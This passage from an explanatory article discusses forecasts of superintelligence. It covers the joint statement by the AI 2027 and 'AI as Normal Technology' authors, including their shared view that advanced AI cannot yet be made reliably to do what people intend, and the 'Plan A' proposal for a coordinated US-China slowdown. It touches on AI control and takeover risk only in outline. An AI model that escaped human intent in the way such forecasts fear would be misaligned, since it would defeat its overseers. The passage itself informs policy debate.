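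Neither side's evidence settles what a superintelligence could do. Chatbots spread much faster than electric motors did, but a worker can try a chatbot without rebuilding a factory. The history of electricity is also limited evidence, because electricity could not help anyone redesign the factory.

In November 2025, members of both groups published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone develops and deploys "strong AGI", roughly the kind of AI the scenario describes, which would not be normal. They also agreed that strong AGI may not arrive this decade, that AI will matter at least as much as the internet, and that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably do what people intend. They still disagree mostly about whether strong AGI will come soon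 and how quickly the world would change if it did.

In 2026 the AI Futures Project followed the scenario with "Plan A", a proposal rather than a forecast. It calls for the United States and China to slow down together and check each other's compliance. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the development of superintelligence should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Even then, the economy might double every year, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If governments accepted the plan, most of the dates in Clark's list would move years later, even if the original forecast of what AI companies could do was right.
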